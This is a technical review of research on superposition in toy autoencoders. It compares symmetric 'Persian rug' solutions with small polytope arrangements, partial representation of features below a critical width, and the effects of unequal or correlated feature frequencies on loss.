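Cowsik and colleagues also plotted the loss against ρ for trained networks, for Persian rug matrices with numerically optimised gain and bias, and for the best linear networks. The loss of the trained networks drops steeply as soon as ρ rises above zero, at a rate that depends on p, and stays below the linear loss until ρ is close to 1. The Persian rug matrices give essentially the same curve as the trained networks.

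The rug has the lowest interference variance possible at its width. If the loss increases with that variance, no other symmetric network with Gaussian interference can have a lower loss, so the trained networks do as well as the best network of this kind. The comparison also directly tests the claim that individual weights don't matter, because the trained networks' losses match the rug's even though their weight matrices lack its carpet pattern.

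Cowsik and colleagues conclude from this agreement that trained networks learn the optimal symmetric algorithm. Two different algorithms can have the same loss, so equal losses alone would not prove this. The heat maps provide the missing evidence by showing that the large trained networks have nearly equal rows and well-spread weights.

But the comparison includes no networks with concentrated interference, such as the opposed pairs that do better at ρ = 1/2. Opposed pairs are easy to write down, and at this width, with p = 0.045, their loss is 0.34 thousandths per feature. The symmetric solution's loss is nearly five times as high, at 1.6 thousandths. Training large networks evidently doesn't produce opposed pairs, since the trained networks' loss matches the rug's and their Λ is low, whereas opposed pairs have Λ = 1.

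### Polytopes in small networks

Smaller networks do find opposed pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained tied networks with 400 equal features and 30 hidden dimensions at different levels of sparsity. To describe the result, they defined the share of a dimension that feature i occupies as

D_i = ‖f_i‖² / Σ_j ⟨f̂_i, f_j⟩²,

where f_i is the feature's direction and f̂_i is the same direction scaled to length one. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own has D_i = 1, each member of an opposed pair has 1/2, and a feature that the network leaves out has 0.

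In the symmetric solution, every feature has the same share, ρ, which can be any fraction. In the small networks, the shares instead cluster at a few values, each corresponding to a regular arrangement in one, two or three dimensions. The table lists these shares and the value of Λ that follows from the angles in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
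| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.71 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.58 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.61 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.54 |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with its top face turned by 45°. Several of these shapes are also solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues explain the resemblance by considering inputs with a single active feature. If the directions of the represented features have length one and there is no bias, minimising the error on such inputs is the same type of problem, with a slightly different form of repulsion.

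The network fills its 30 dimensions with many small shapes in subspaces at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle in a plane and an opposed pair on a line perpendicular to it. The observed shares are therefore 2/3 of a dimension for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each feature in the pair, rather than the average of 3/5 for all five.

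The argument for large n fails in these networks for two reasons. Each output receives interference from at most seven other features, so the central limit theorem does not apply and the loss depends on the exact angles. The rows of W also differ. A feature's squared overlaps with all others add up to 1 in an opposed pair and 1/2 in a triangle, so a network with both shapes has two values of the interference variance. Since the shares can't add up to more than 30, a network built only from the shapes in the table can represent at most 80 of its 400 features. The rest get no direction, although all the features are equally frequent and important.

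The number of features alone can't explain the difference from the networks of Cowsik and colleagues, because their example with nearly equal gains has only 512 features. The two sets of experiments also differ in width, sparsity and whether the weights are tied. Tying is probably not the cause, since Guo and colleagues trained tied networks with 10,000 features and found nearly equal lengths and biases once the layer was wide enough.

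At least for the training method and the range of p and ρ that Cowsik and colleagues used, the low values of Λ at n = 8,192 contradict Elhage and colleagues' expectation that size would matter little. In Elhage and colleagues' account, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubles the number of features that the network learns, which would mean more copies of the same small shapes.

But the small shapes don't become worse solutions as the network grows. At ρ = 1/2, the loss per feature of opposed pairs doesn't depend on n, and neither does the loss that the Gaussian formula gives for the symmetric solution. If pairs are better at n = 128, they are also better at n = 8,192. They are therefore absent from large networks because gradient descent can't reach them from its starting weights. One plausible reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space all overlap slightly, so no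 particular feature stands out as a partner for another. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was probably partly specific to their toy model.

### A second replacement experiment

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also replaced trained weights with designed ones, but for a different task. The network has 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, and output i should equal ReLU(x_i). The hidden neurons use ReLU, the outputs are linear, and there are no biases. Each input is nonzero with probability 0.02, and nonzero values are uniform between −1 and 1, so on average two features are active. Computing each ReLU separately would take 100 neurons, so the network has to share its 50 neurons among the features to handle them all.

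Whether a trained network computes all the features or only some of them depends on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained to minimise the squared error computed half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest, while one trained to minimise the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well. A higher power penalises large errors, such as those from ignoring a feature, more heavily. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3% of the mean with the fourth power and 100% with the square. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly even results to the fourth power.

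In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it activates strongly. The encoding weights onto these neurons are 0.34 ± 0.06, and those onto all other neurons are −0.02 ± 0.01. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The decoder is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. To check that the codeword identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's hidden activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output.

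This suggested a description with three scalars: one encoding weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse decoder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted these scalars first to the trained network's own codewords and then to codewords they generated without training. Some designs are biregular, meaning that all codewords have the same length and all neurons belong to the same number of codewords. For some designs, they also swapped neurons between codewords at random and kept each swap that did not increase the sum of squared overlaps.

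| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three scalars | 1.13 |
| Designed, biregular, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Designed, random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Designed, biregular | 1.67 |
| Designed, random | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, the others ignored | about 28 |

The best designed codewords thus do as well as the trained ones when both have only three adjustable numbers. The remaining gap is smaller than it looks because the loss grows with the fourth power of the error, so increasing every error by 3% would raise the loss by 13%. Most of the gap comes from variation among the large encoding weights and from small differences between the decoder and the pseudoinverse. With individually fitted encoding weights and a pseudoinverse decoder, the ratio falls to 1.05. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can explain about two thirds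 of the variation in the large weights by the number of codewords that share each neuron, but they don't explain the rest.

As in the autoencoder, a designed pattern and a few tuned numbers can replace most of the detail in the trained weights. The designs also improve in a similar way, since the exchanges reduce a sum of squared overlaps, and the Persian rug minimises such a sum exactly. But in the autoencoder, the gain, the bias and the interference variance determine the loss through a formula. Here the three scalars are not enough to determine the loss, because it also depends on the codewords. With only two active features on average, no central limit theorem removes this dependence, so codewords of the same length can have losses that differ by a factor of 1.7.

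The gains also differ. When a single feature is active with a positive value, the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returns about 0.81 of that value, whereas the autoencoder combines a negative bias with a gain above 1. Their network has no threshold at its outputs, so it can limit leakage onto absent features only by shrinking all its outputs.

Borobia and colleagues repeated the loss comparison in networks of this kind with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. With the best linear decoder for each encoder, training on the fourth-power loss brought interference to within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum, while training on the squared loss left it at 19 to 32 times the minimum. Untrained random encoders again came within 2% of the minimum at 50 neurons and 0.3% at 400.

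Training on the fourth power still improved the encoder in another respect. Borobia and colleagues measured how many features can be active at once before a linear probe can no longer reliably detect the hardest one, assuming that active features have the value 1. This limit was 42% higher for trained than for random encoders at 50 neurons, and 18% higher at 400. The advantage may have shrunk because the exact arrangement matters less in larger networks, or because the training budget was the same at every width.

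### Limits of the evidence

Each of the four heat maps can miss some departures from the symmetric solution. A network made of opposed pairs has equal diagonal entries, equal biases and equal interference variances, so only Λ would reveal it. The small networks show a patch of low variation near p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. Every feature can have an opposed partner at exactly ρ = 0.5, so low variation there doesn't by itself indicate the Gaussian solution.

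Features that the network leaves out pose the opposite problem. Λ does not depend on the size of a row, so a row of tiny, noise-like weights can have a low value. The diagonal entries would reveal such rows, but the variance of these entries averages over all features. If a network with gain 1.29 left out 1% of its features, the variance would be 0.016, compared with 0.42 if it left out half. On a linear colour scale that covers both cases, the first would be hard to tell from zero, although at n = 8,192 it means 82 missing features. A histogram of the diagonal entries would show them clearly. Guo and colleagues later plotted the distribution of lengths and found two groups of equal features in narrow networks.

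The variance of the diagonal entries also depends on their scale. In very narrow layers, the best gain of a symmetric network is close to zero, so the variance can be small even if one diagonal entry is twice as large as another. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would avoid this.

Cowsik and colleagues drew active feature values uniformly from [0, 1] for all their networks. The bound on the interference variance holds for any distribution with the same variance, and the Gaussian argument needs only finite moments, so symmetry should not depend on this choice in the limit. The choice probably does affect the size at which symmetry appears, since a network with exponentially distributed values needs about 2.7 times as many active features as one with uniform values to reach the same Lyapunov ratio.

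The use of a single optimiser matters more, because the trained networks at ρ = 1/2 end far above the lowest known loss. Another optimiser, another scale of starting weights or a longer run might lead to a different solution. Even with two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result, because single runs often ended in poorer arrangements. Starting some runs of the large networks from opposed pairs would be a useful test. If training preserved the pairs, the symmetric solution would be one of several stable outcomes, and which one a run reached would depend on its starting weights.

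## Narrow networks that leave some equal features out

When the hidden layer is narrow enough, training gives some features a direction and leaves the rest with almost none, even if all the features are statistically identical. Guo and colleagues found this in tied networks with 10,000 features, of which an average of 50 are active per input (p = 0.005). These networks violate the symmetric solution's assumption that every feature has the same gain.

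### Two groups of identical features

At the start of each run, every feature has a random unit vector and a bias of zero. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, with 10,000 new inputs at each step. Training for 50,000 steps gave the same results.

In narrow networks, the final feature lengths form two clusters, one near zero and one of order one. Lengths are nearly equal within each cluster, and so are the biases. In wider networks the cluster near zero contains fewer features, and it is empty at and above what Guo and colleagues call the critical width, m\*. The features near zero all started at length one and training shrank them, so they are not features that training had yet to learn.

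The best output for a feature the network leaves out is the feature's mean, p/2, which requires a small positive bias. But the trained biases are usually negative, so the output is always zero. The gradient on the bias is then zero too, so training no longer changes it. Outputting zero instead of the mean adds p²/4 to the squared error for each such feature, which is less than 0.4% of the feature's variance.

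To count the represented features without choosing a cutoff, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio. In terms of the squared lengths W_ii, it is

K = (Σ_i W_ii)² / Σ_i W_ii².

If 6,000 features have the same length and 4,000 have length zero, K is 6,000. Multiplying all lengths by a constant doesn't change K. The fraction K/n equals 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the diagonal entries divided by their mean, so K/n also measures how far a network is from having equal gains. K was larger than m at every width Guo and colleagues tested, so a network with partial representation still uses superposition for the features it keeps.

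### In what sense this is a phase transition

Elhage and colleagues had already described this model in terms of phase changes. They found that whether an extra feature got no direction, shared a dimension or had one to itself depended on its importance and sparsity. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, features with the same importance and sparsity end up in different groups.

Guo and colleagues describe the change at m\* as a continuous phase transition, with K/n as its order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. K/n is below 1 in narrow networks and equal to 1 in wide ones, and it reaches 1 without a jump. The transition is sharp only in the limit where np and m are large but much smaller than n.

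The transition is continuous in the fraction of represented features, although each feature's length is either close to zero or of order one. Similarly, the proportion of ice in a glass of water can change smoothly although each part of the mixture is either solid or liquid. Physicists expect large fluctuations near many continuous transitions, but with ten random seeds, Guo and colleagues found only a mild increase in the variation of K/n just below m\* and no peak in the relative variation of the loss.

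### Why dropping features lowers the loss

Dropping some features can lower the average loss, as the numbers in the earlier comparison with the linear network show. At p = 0.001, the symmetric solution has a loss per feature of 269 millionths at ρ = 0.005 and 157 millionths at ρ = 0.01. A network with ρ = 0.005 can drop half of its features and give the other half 0.01 dimensions each. The dropped features then have a loss of 333 millionths each and the others 157, so the average is 245, which is lower than 269.

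The approximation of Guo and colleagues generalises this example. They let K features form an ideal symmetric set in all m dimensions and give the other n − K features no weight. The dropped features cause no interference, so the interference variance for the others is (p/3 − p²/4)(K/m − 1). If g(h) is the loss of the symmetric solution with h dimensions per feature, the loss per feature is

L(K) = (K/n) g(m/K) + (1 − K/n)(p/3 − p²/4).

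Guo and colleagues also average over the number of represented features that are active, which matters when that number is small. They then choose the K between m and n that gives the lowest loss. The predicted K and loss agree well with those of the trained networks.

Choosing K amounts to maximizing the reduction in loss per dimension. Representing a feature with h dimensions reduces the loss by p/3 − p²/4 − g(h). A layer of width m has room for m/h such features, so the total reduction is m/h times this amount. When h is very small, interference swamps each feature, and when h is large, the extra dimensions go to features that the network already reproduces well, so the best value, h\*, lies in between. If m/n is less than h\*, the network should represent only m/h\* features. If m/n is greater, it should represent all n.

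Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use an arrangement of the same form to prove their lower bound for power activations. They put nearly minimal overlaps in one block of W and zeros everywhere else, then optimise the size of the block. Their proof shows that such a network performs well, but not that the best network has to leave out features.

### The critical width

For a rough value of m\*, Guo and colleagues insert the loss formula for rare features into L(K). With K features in m dimensions, each represented feature has a loss of about (p²K/6m) ln(1/p), so

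L(K) ≈ (K/n)(p²K/6m) ln(1/p) + (1 − K/n)(p/3).

The interference term grows as K², while the saving from representing more features grows only as K. Setting the derivative to zero gives K = m/(p ln(1/p)), and this reaches n at

m\* ≈ np ln(1/p).

In the main experiment, the transition is at 50 × ln 200, or about 265 dimensions. The corresponding compression ratio ρ is p ln(1/p), or 0.026. This ratio depends only on p, so the transition does not move to smaller ρ as the network grows at fixed p.

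This width is twice the value of about 132 that comes from only equating the loss of a represented feature with that of a dropped one, because adding a feature to the represented group also increases the interference for every feature already in it. This effect doubles the loss caused by adding the feature.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of active features and found that dividing the critical widths by np ln(1/p) gives the same value each time. This supports the scaling well, but the constant in front of it is less certain. At m = np ln(1/p), the threshold of the symmetric solution is √(2/3), or 0.82, however small p is. About four fifths of active features fall below that threshold, but the loss formula assumes that very few do.

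The constant can be corrected by keeping these silenced features in the calculation. Give each represented feature h = c p ln(1/p) dimensions and let p go to zero. The interference then vanishes, but the threshold stays at θ = √(2/(3c)). An active feature with value u produces a(u − θ) if u exceeds θ, and zero otherwise. With the best gain, representing the feature saves p(1 − θ)(2 + θ)²/12. The saving per dimension is highest at θ = 0.72, which corresponds to c = 1.30. The critical width is then

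m\* ≈ 1.3 np ln(1/p),

or 344 for the main experiment. Minimising the full scalar loss numerically at p = 0.005 gives about 345. Guo and colleagues count their trained networks as fully represented from a width of 350, so the agreement is close. At the transition, the loss is still about half that of a network that always returns zero.

The corrected calculation also accounts for how the distribution of active values affects m\*. Guo and colleagues kept the mean active value fixed and found that m\* falls as the values become more variable. Their rough formula gives the opposite trend because its constant, 4Var(u)/E[u²], is zero when all active values are equal. They report this failure, but their full approximation, solved numerically, follows the measured trend. In the corrected limit, c is 2 for equal values and 1.3 for uniform ones. When all active values are equal, any threshold below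 that value allows full recovery, so the best choice is the smallest share that keeps the threshold there.

The support-recovery guarantee of Ivanitskiy and colleagues requires a similar width, but with ln n (9.2 in the main experiment) in place of ln(1/p) (5.3). Guo and colleagues suggest that, as width decreases, training starts to leave features out at the same width where a single thresholding step stops working.

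### The symmetry that remains

When a narrow network represents only some of the equal features, those features still follow the symmetric solution. They have nearly equal lengths and biases, and treating them as a symmetric set of K features predicts the loss well. The network's loss therefore depends on K and on the values of a, b and σ for this group.

Neither the data nor the random starting weights favour any feature, so over many runs each feature must have the same chance, K/n, of getting a direction. Any single network breaks this symmetry between features, which physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking, but the average over runs preserves it. The large-scale results are still reproducible. When Guo and colleagues repeated runs with ten seeds, the differences in loss and in K/n were too small to see in their plots.

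If the represented group is large enough for its interference to be Gaussian with a fixed variance, the best share h\* doesn't depend on m. Below the critical width, K/m should then be constant, at about 29 features per dimension for p = 0.005, and the loss should fall linearly with m. But the measured ratio peaks near the transition. It has to fall beyond the peak because K can't exceed n. It is probably lower before the peak because the groups are small. A group of 1,000 features has only five active on average, and the number varies a lot between inputs. Guo and colleagues show that such variation increases the loss from interference, which makes dense packing less worthwhile.

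### Comparison with the Persian rug account

Cowsik et al. and Guo et al. agree on how the loss scales far below and far above the critical width, but they differ on what a narrow network does. According to Cowsik et al., all features share one gain, and the network reduces this gain or makes the bias more negative when interference is strong. According to Guo et al., the network reproduces some features fairly well and ignores the others.

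These two strategies are hard to tell apart on a plot of the loss. At half the critical width and p = 0.005, the scalar formula gives a loss per feature of 0.00137 for the symmetric solution and 0.00126 for a network that drops half its features. Guo and colleagues also trained networks whose directions were all forced to have the same length. These networks can't drop any features, yet their loss curve bends much like that of the unconstrained networks. The match between the loss of trained networks and that of the Persian rug matrix is therefore weak evidence that very narrow networks represent all their features.

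Cowsik and colleagues saw unequal diagonal entries at n = 128 when p and ρ were both small, which is also where partial representation should occur. But they attributed the inequality to the small size of the matrix, and this fits their report that symmetry emerges as n grows, throughout the range of p and ρ. The critical ratio depends on p and not on n. Features that drop out at n = 128 because the layer is too narrow should therefore also drop out at n = 8,192 with the same p and ρ, so inequality that disappears in large networks must have another cause.

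Unfinished training may be part of that cause. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained small tied networks with 20 equal features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At p = 0.01, about 82% of the features still shared dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features seldom appear in a batch, so the network learns them slowly. The stopping rule of Cowsik and colleagues could end a run before the network has learned such features. A feature with p = 0.005 is active only about five times per step in their batches, compared with about 50 times in those of Guo and colleagues.

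Partial representation could still occur in the large networks of Cowsik and colleagues. At p = 0.01 it should occur only for ρ below about 0.06, which is a thin strip at the edge of their heat maps. The two papers agree on most combinations of p and ρ, which lie outside this strip. Equal gains inside the strip at n = 8,192 would contradict the theory of Guo and colleagues unless training had stopped too early. A histogram of the gains at ρ = 0.03 would show whether partial representation occurs, because the theory predicts that about half of the features should be missing there.

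Bal provides a small check above the critical width. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and p = 0.01, ρ is 0.125, about twice the critical ratio. All the features had directions of appreciable length, with a mean squared length of 1.40, and each overlapped slightly with many others. So it seems that all features are represented above the critical width even when fewer than two are active on average.

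The networks of Cowsik and colleagues also have separate encoding and decoding weights, but this alone should not prevent the split, because the argument about the return per dimension uses only the bound on interference variance, which holds for both tied and untied networks. Untied weights do allow better solutions than partial representation. At p = 0.005, the circular blocks described earlier, with 200 features in every three dimensions, would remove at least 1.8 times as much error per dimension as the best Gaussian arrangement, but training evidently doesn't produce them.

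### Gaussian tails and correlated features

Guo and colleagues list the Gaussian approximation, which slightly overestimates the loss, as one of the limitations of their work. The error matters less near the transition, because the skewness that causes it depends mainly on m/n and vanishes as m/n goes to zero. At the critical width of the main experiment, m/n is only about 0.035.

They also assume that features correspond to single directions, and they study the expected loss over all inputs, not the loss after training on a finite dataset. No one has tested whether the transition occurs with other architectures or loss functions.

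The experiments include correlations only in a form that keeps all features equivalent. The number of active features in each input comes from a distribution with adjustable variance, and the features themselves are chosen at random. With 20 active features on average, the transition still occurs, and the critical width increases with the variance. Inputs with unusually many active features have more interference, which increases the loss from representing every feature. Above the critical width, the loss rises roughly in proportion to the variance. Below it, the loss hardly changes, because most of it comes from dropped features, whose error depends only on how often each one is active.

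Guo and colleagues expect different behaviour when the variance is very large. In the extreme case, either all features are active or none are, and a single direction is enough to record which.

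## Networks trained on features of unequal frequency

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones. The frequencies of features in text probably vary as widely. If each feature i is active with its own probability p_i, relabelling the features changes the data distribution, so symmetry no longer implies that the rows of W share the same gain, bias and interference variance. In trained networks, all three vary with feature frequency. The loss still falls roughly as 1/m, though, as long as every feature still has a direction and the frequencies don't fall too steeply.

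### Loss and width for three frequency distributions

Liu and colleagues trained tied networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. On average, one feature was active per input. The feature frequencies fell with rank i exponentially (as e^(−i/400)), as a power law (i^(−1.2)), or linearly (as n − i).

Liu and colleagues controlled the number of represented features by changing the optimiser. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every direction a little at each step, so a direction survives only if it lowers the reconstruction error enough. With a decay rate of 0.1, the networks kept about m features and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. They also defined a weight-growth rule, with a rate of −1, that moves the length of every direction towards 1. Under this rule, every feature kept a direction, producing strong superposition.

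Under weak superposition, nearly all of the loss came from the dropped features. Active values ranged from 0 to 2 in these networks, so each dropped feature added about 4p_i/3. The loss was therefore roughly proportional to the total frequency in the tail of the distribution. If p_i is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, the total frequency beyond rank m is proportional to m^(−(α−1)), and the measured exponents were close to α − 1. The exponential and linear distributions gave no power law.

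Under strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law in m for all three distributions. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linear frequencies. At equal width, strong superposition also gave the lower loss.

### Why small overlaps give 1/m

Liu and colleagues explain the exponent by considering inputs with a single active feature j, of value v. Output i is W_ij v before the bias and the ReLU are applied. If the directions have length one and spread evenly, and n is much larger than m, the typical W_ij² is about 1/m by Welch's bound. The squared error from overlaps therefore scales as 1/m, however often the active feature occurs.

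The argument needs the bias because the leakage onto absent features would otherwise be far too large. With 10,240 features in 1,024 dimensions, the squared leakage from one active feature of value v adds up to about 10v². The ReLU removes the negative half, but the rest is still five times the error of a network that always returns zero. A negative bias of about the same size as the overlaps can suppress this leakage. It also lowers the active feature's output by an amount of order 1/√m, which leaves a squared error of order 1/m. This error is about the same for every active feature, so the total depends on how many features are active and very little on which ones.

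In a second set of runs, with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0 to 2. The loss fell as a power of m with an exponent of about

max{1, 2(α − 1)},

which exceeds 1 only when α is above 1.5. They explain the steeper fall by dividing the features into two groups. About m²/2 of the more frequent features have directions longer than 1 and small overlaps. The rarer ones have shorter directions and overlap strongly with one another. If the error on a rare feature hardly depends on m, these features add a loss proportional to the sum of i^(−α) beyond rank m²/2, which is a multiple of m^(−2(α−1)).

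This explanation has gaps. The number m²/2 is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally. This limit does not apply if the overlaps are small but unequal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's construction fits m³ or more directions into m dimensions with overlaps of order 1/√m. The rule for the exponent, which Liu and colleagues present as an observation, is also unlikely to hold at all widths. If the loss is a sum of two powers of m, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates, unless its coefficient also shrinks. When Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with widths from 50 to 150, the exponent for α above 1.5 rose less than the rule 2(α − 1) implies.

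They also found that the loss was roughly proportional to the mean number of active features, whereas the formula for the symmetric solution contains the square of that mean. Both can be correct. When an input has one active feature, only that feature causes interference, so the loss rises in proportion to the number of such inputs. When many features are active together, their interference adds up, and every active feature has a larger error. The tests covered means from 1 to about 7.5 with α = 1, a range that includes the change from one behaviour to the other.

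### The part of the symmetry that the optimiser imposes

In a tied network, a feature's gain is the squared length of its direction. A rule that moves all lengths towards 1 makes the gains nearly equal and stops the network from dropping features. The runs with strong superposition show that the loss falls as 1/m when every feature keeps a direction of similar length. They don't show that training on features of unequal frequency leads to such a solution without such a rule.

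The lengths still form two groups, one slightly above 1 for frequent features and one slightly below 1 for rare ones. This is probably because the growth rule has no effect at a length of exactly 1, so the reconstruction error determines on which side a direction settles. For frequent features, a gain above 1 makes up for the negative bias. For many rare features, the error might be lowest with no direction, so unmodified training may leave out some of the features in the shorter group.

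Guo and colleagues trained tied networks without weight decay or growth, with 10,000 features and p_i proportional to i^(−α). In narrow networks, the more frequent features were more likely to get a direction. As α increased, the width needed to represent all features rose and the loss at a given width fell.

The delay comes from the rarest features. At α = 0.2, with ten active features on average, activation probabilities range from 0.005 for the most frequent feature to 0.0008 for the rarest, with a mean of 0.001. Representing the rarest feature reduces the error by about 20% less than representing an average one. But the rarest feature receives no less interference from all the others, so the layer has to be wider before giving it a direction reduces the overall error.

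Features divide clearly into represented and missing ones only up to about α = 1. At α = 2, Guo and colleagues found that lengths varied continuously with rank even in narrow networks, so no definite number of features was missing.

### Why the isotropic approximation misses the fall in loss

In narrow networks, unequal frequencies lower the loss because the missing features are the rarest ones. The loss also falls in wide networks, where no features are missing. For wide networks, the approximation that Guo and colleagues used for equally frequent features gives the wrong answer.

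That approximation is isotropic, meaning that every represented feature has interference of the same variance. Let p̄ be the mean activation probability, so that np̄ features are active on average. For rare features with values uniform on [0, 1], the common variance is about np̄/(3m). In wide layers the leading-order loss of feature i is ½p_i σ² ln(1/p_i), and if all features share one threshold, the logarithm becomes ln(1/p̄). The total loss is then

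½ ln(1/p̄) · (np̄/3m) · Σ p_i = (np̄)² ln(1/p̄)/(6m).

The formula contains only the sum of the feature frequencies, so the approximation predicts the same loss for every α. Trained networks, however, reach a lower loss when frequencies are unequal by treating frequent and rare features differently.

To measure the difference in treatment, Guo and colleagues use the leverage score. If F̂ is the matrix whose columns f̂_i are the directions scaled to length one, the leverage score of feature i is

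h_i = f̂_iᵀ (F̂F̂ᵀ)⁻¹ f̂_i.

As before, the scores add up to m, so h_i is the feature's share of the width. A feature at right angles to all others has h_i = 1. When the directions form a nearly tight frame, the squared overlaps of feature i with all others add up to about 1/h_i − 1, so a feature with a larger share has less interference. In a trained network with α = 0.2, this relation held closely for individual features.

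Guo and colleagues then let each feature have its own length, bias and share, with the shares adding up to m, and expanded the loss around the solution for equal features. For every setting they tested, a more frequent feature got

- a larger share of the width, and so less interference;
- a less negative bias;
- a shorter direction.

A frequent feature needs a lower threshold because it has less interference and is absent from a smaller share of inputs. Its gain can then be closer to 1, since there is less bias to offset. A short direction also reduces its interference with other features, which matters more for a frequent feature because it interferes more often.

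The expansion also gives the change in loss:

L ≈ L_equal − c Σ (p_i − p̄)², with c > 0.

If the network's parameters stayed fixed, the loss would change in proportion to each p_i − p̄. These differences sum to zero, so their effects cancel, and adjusting the parameters to the frequencies can only lower the loss.

In the trained networks, all three changes were in the predicted directions but smaller than calculated. The calculation assumes that no frequency is far from the mean, which requires α ln n to be much less than 1. At α = 0.2 and n = 10,000, it is 1.8.

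### A weighted bound on the interference

Extending Welch's argument to unequal frequencies helps to explain both the 1/m law and the fall in loss. Scale each row of W so that its diagonal entry is 1, and then multiply W_ij by √(p_i p_j). The new matrix still has rank at most m, and its trace is np̄. The earlier proof then gives

Σ_{i≠j} p_i p_j W_ij² ≥ (np̄)²/m − Σ p_i².

For rare features, a third of the left side is the mean total interference variance of the active features, the quantity that matters most for the loss. The first term on the right falls as 1/m and does not depend on how frequencies differ. The second term lowers the bound, and does so more as the frequencies become more unequal. With np̄ held fixed, it lowers the bound by exactly Σ(p_i − p̄)², as in the perturbation result.

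Unit directions f_i reach the bound when Σ p_i f_i f_iᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which means the frame is tight when each feature is weighted by its frequency. The interference variance of feature i is then (np̄/m − p_i)/3. It is lower for frequent features because the total variance is the same for every feature, and the p_i/3 that comes from a feature's own activity doesn't count as interference.

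For n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and ten active features, the minimum loss at α = 0.2 is only 0.7% lower than for equally frequent features. At α = 0.5 it is 13% lower in a tied network, and each of the 26 most frequent features has its own dimension. The network can't quite attain the bound as written at α = 0.5, because the bound would give each of those features more than one dimension. Adapting the thresholds to the individual frequencies lowers the loss slightly more.

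### Symmetry within groups

Features of unequal frequency can still be symmetric within groups. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a network divides its features into groups that don't interfere with one another. The paper studies the frame operator, the m × m matrix Σ f_i f_iᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the features' total squared length along the corresponding eigenvector in the hidden space. Relabelling the features leaves the operator unchanged.

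The condition involves D_i, the share of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues defined from a feature's overlaps. A direction f_i may have parts in several eigenspaces of the frame operator. If each eigenvalue λ counts in proportion to the squared length of f_i in its eigenspace, then

D_i = ‖f_i‖² / mean(λ),

while the leverage score, now computed without scaling the directions to length one, is ‖f_i‖² · mean(1/λ). The mean of 1/λ is never smaller than 1 divided by the mean of λ, so D_i can't exceed the leverage score. The two are equal only if f_i lies entirely in one eigenspace. Since the leverage scores add up to m, the D_i can add up to m only if this is true of every feature.

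In that case the features form groups, one for each distinct eigenvalue. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so features in different groups do not overlap, and each group forms a tight frame in its own subspace. The small shapes that Elhage and colleagues found, such as triangles and opposed pairs, are groups of this kind. The symmetric solution has a single group. A tight frame can contain directions of different lengths, so the theorem does not imply that the gains within a group are equal.

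Ivanov and colleagues checked the condition in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equal features, widths from 16 to 512 and activation probabilities down to 0.01. The sum of the D_i was close to m throughout. The match was worst in runs with the rarest features, where a few directions spread over many eigenspaces, so the theorem is least accurate in the range where superposition helps most.

When features come in a few frequency classes, a natural solution is to give each class its own group of dimensions. The network reaches the weighted bound exactly if each class forms an equal-norm tight frame and gets dimensions in proportion to its mean number of active features. Separating the classes therefore does not increase average interference. For example, suppose a layer of width 950 represents 1,000 features that are active with probability p = 0.01 and 9,000 with p = 0.001. The first class has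 ten active features on average and gets 500 dimensions, and the second has nine and gets 450. The compression ratios are 0.5 and 0.05, and the standard deviations of the interference are 0.058 and 0.080.

The loss of such a network depends on three numbers per class (the gain, bias and variance), and the formulas for equal features apply to each class separately if the interference within it is Gaussian. The network doesn't have to separate the classes, because directions that mix them can reach the same bound. With a continuous range of frequencies there are no natural classes, and the three numbers become smooth functions of p_i, as in the networks of Guo and colleagues.

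### Correlated features

Features remain independent when their frequencies differ, so the interference at output i still carries no information about x_i. If the features are correlated, the interference does carry information about x_i. In the case Guo and colleagues analyse, every pair of features has the same correlation, so the symmetric solution still exists, but with more interference.

Even tiny correlations between features matter, because there are so many pairs. In runs with 10,000 features and 20 active on average, the variance of the number of active features reached 200, ten times its value for independent features. This corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0009 between any two features. An active feature then has on average 29 other features active with it instead of 20, so its interference variance is 45% higher.

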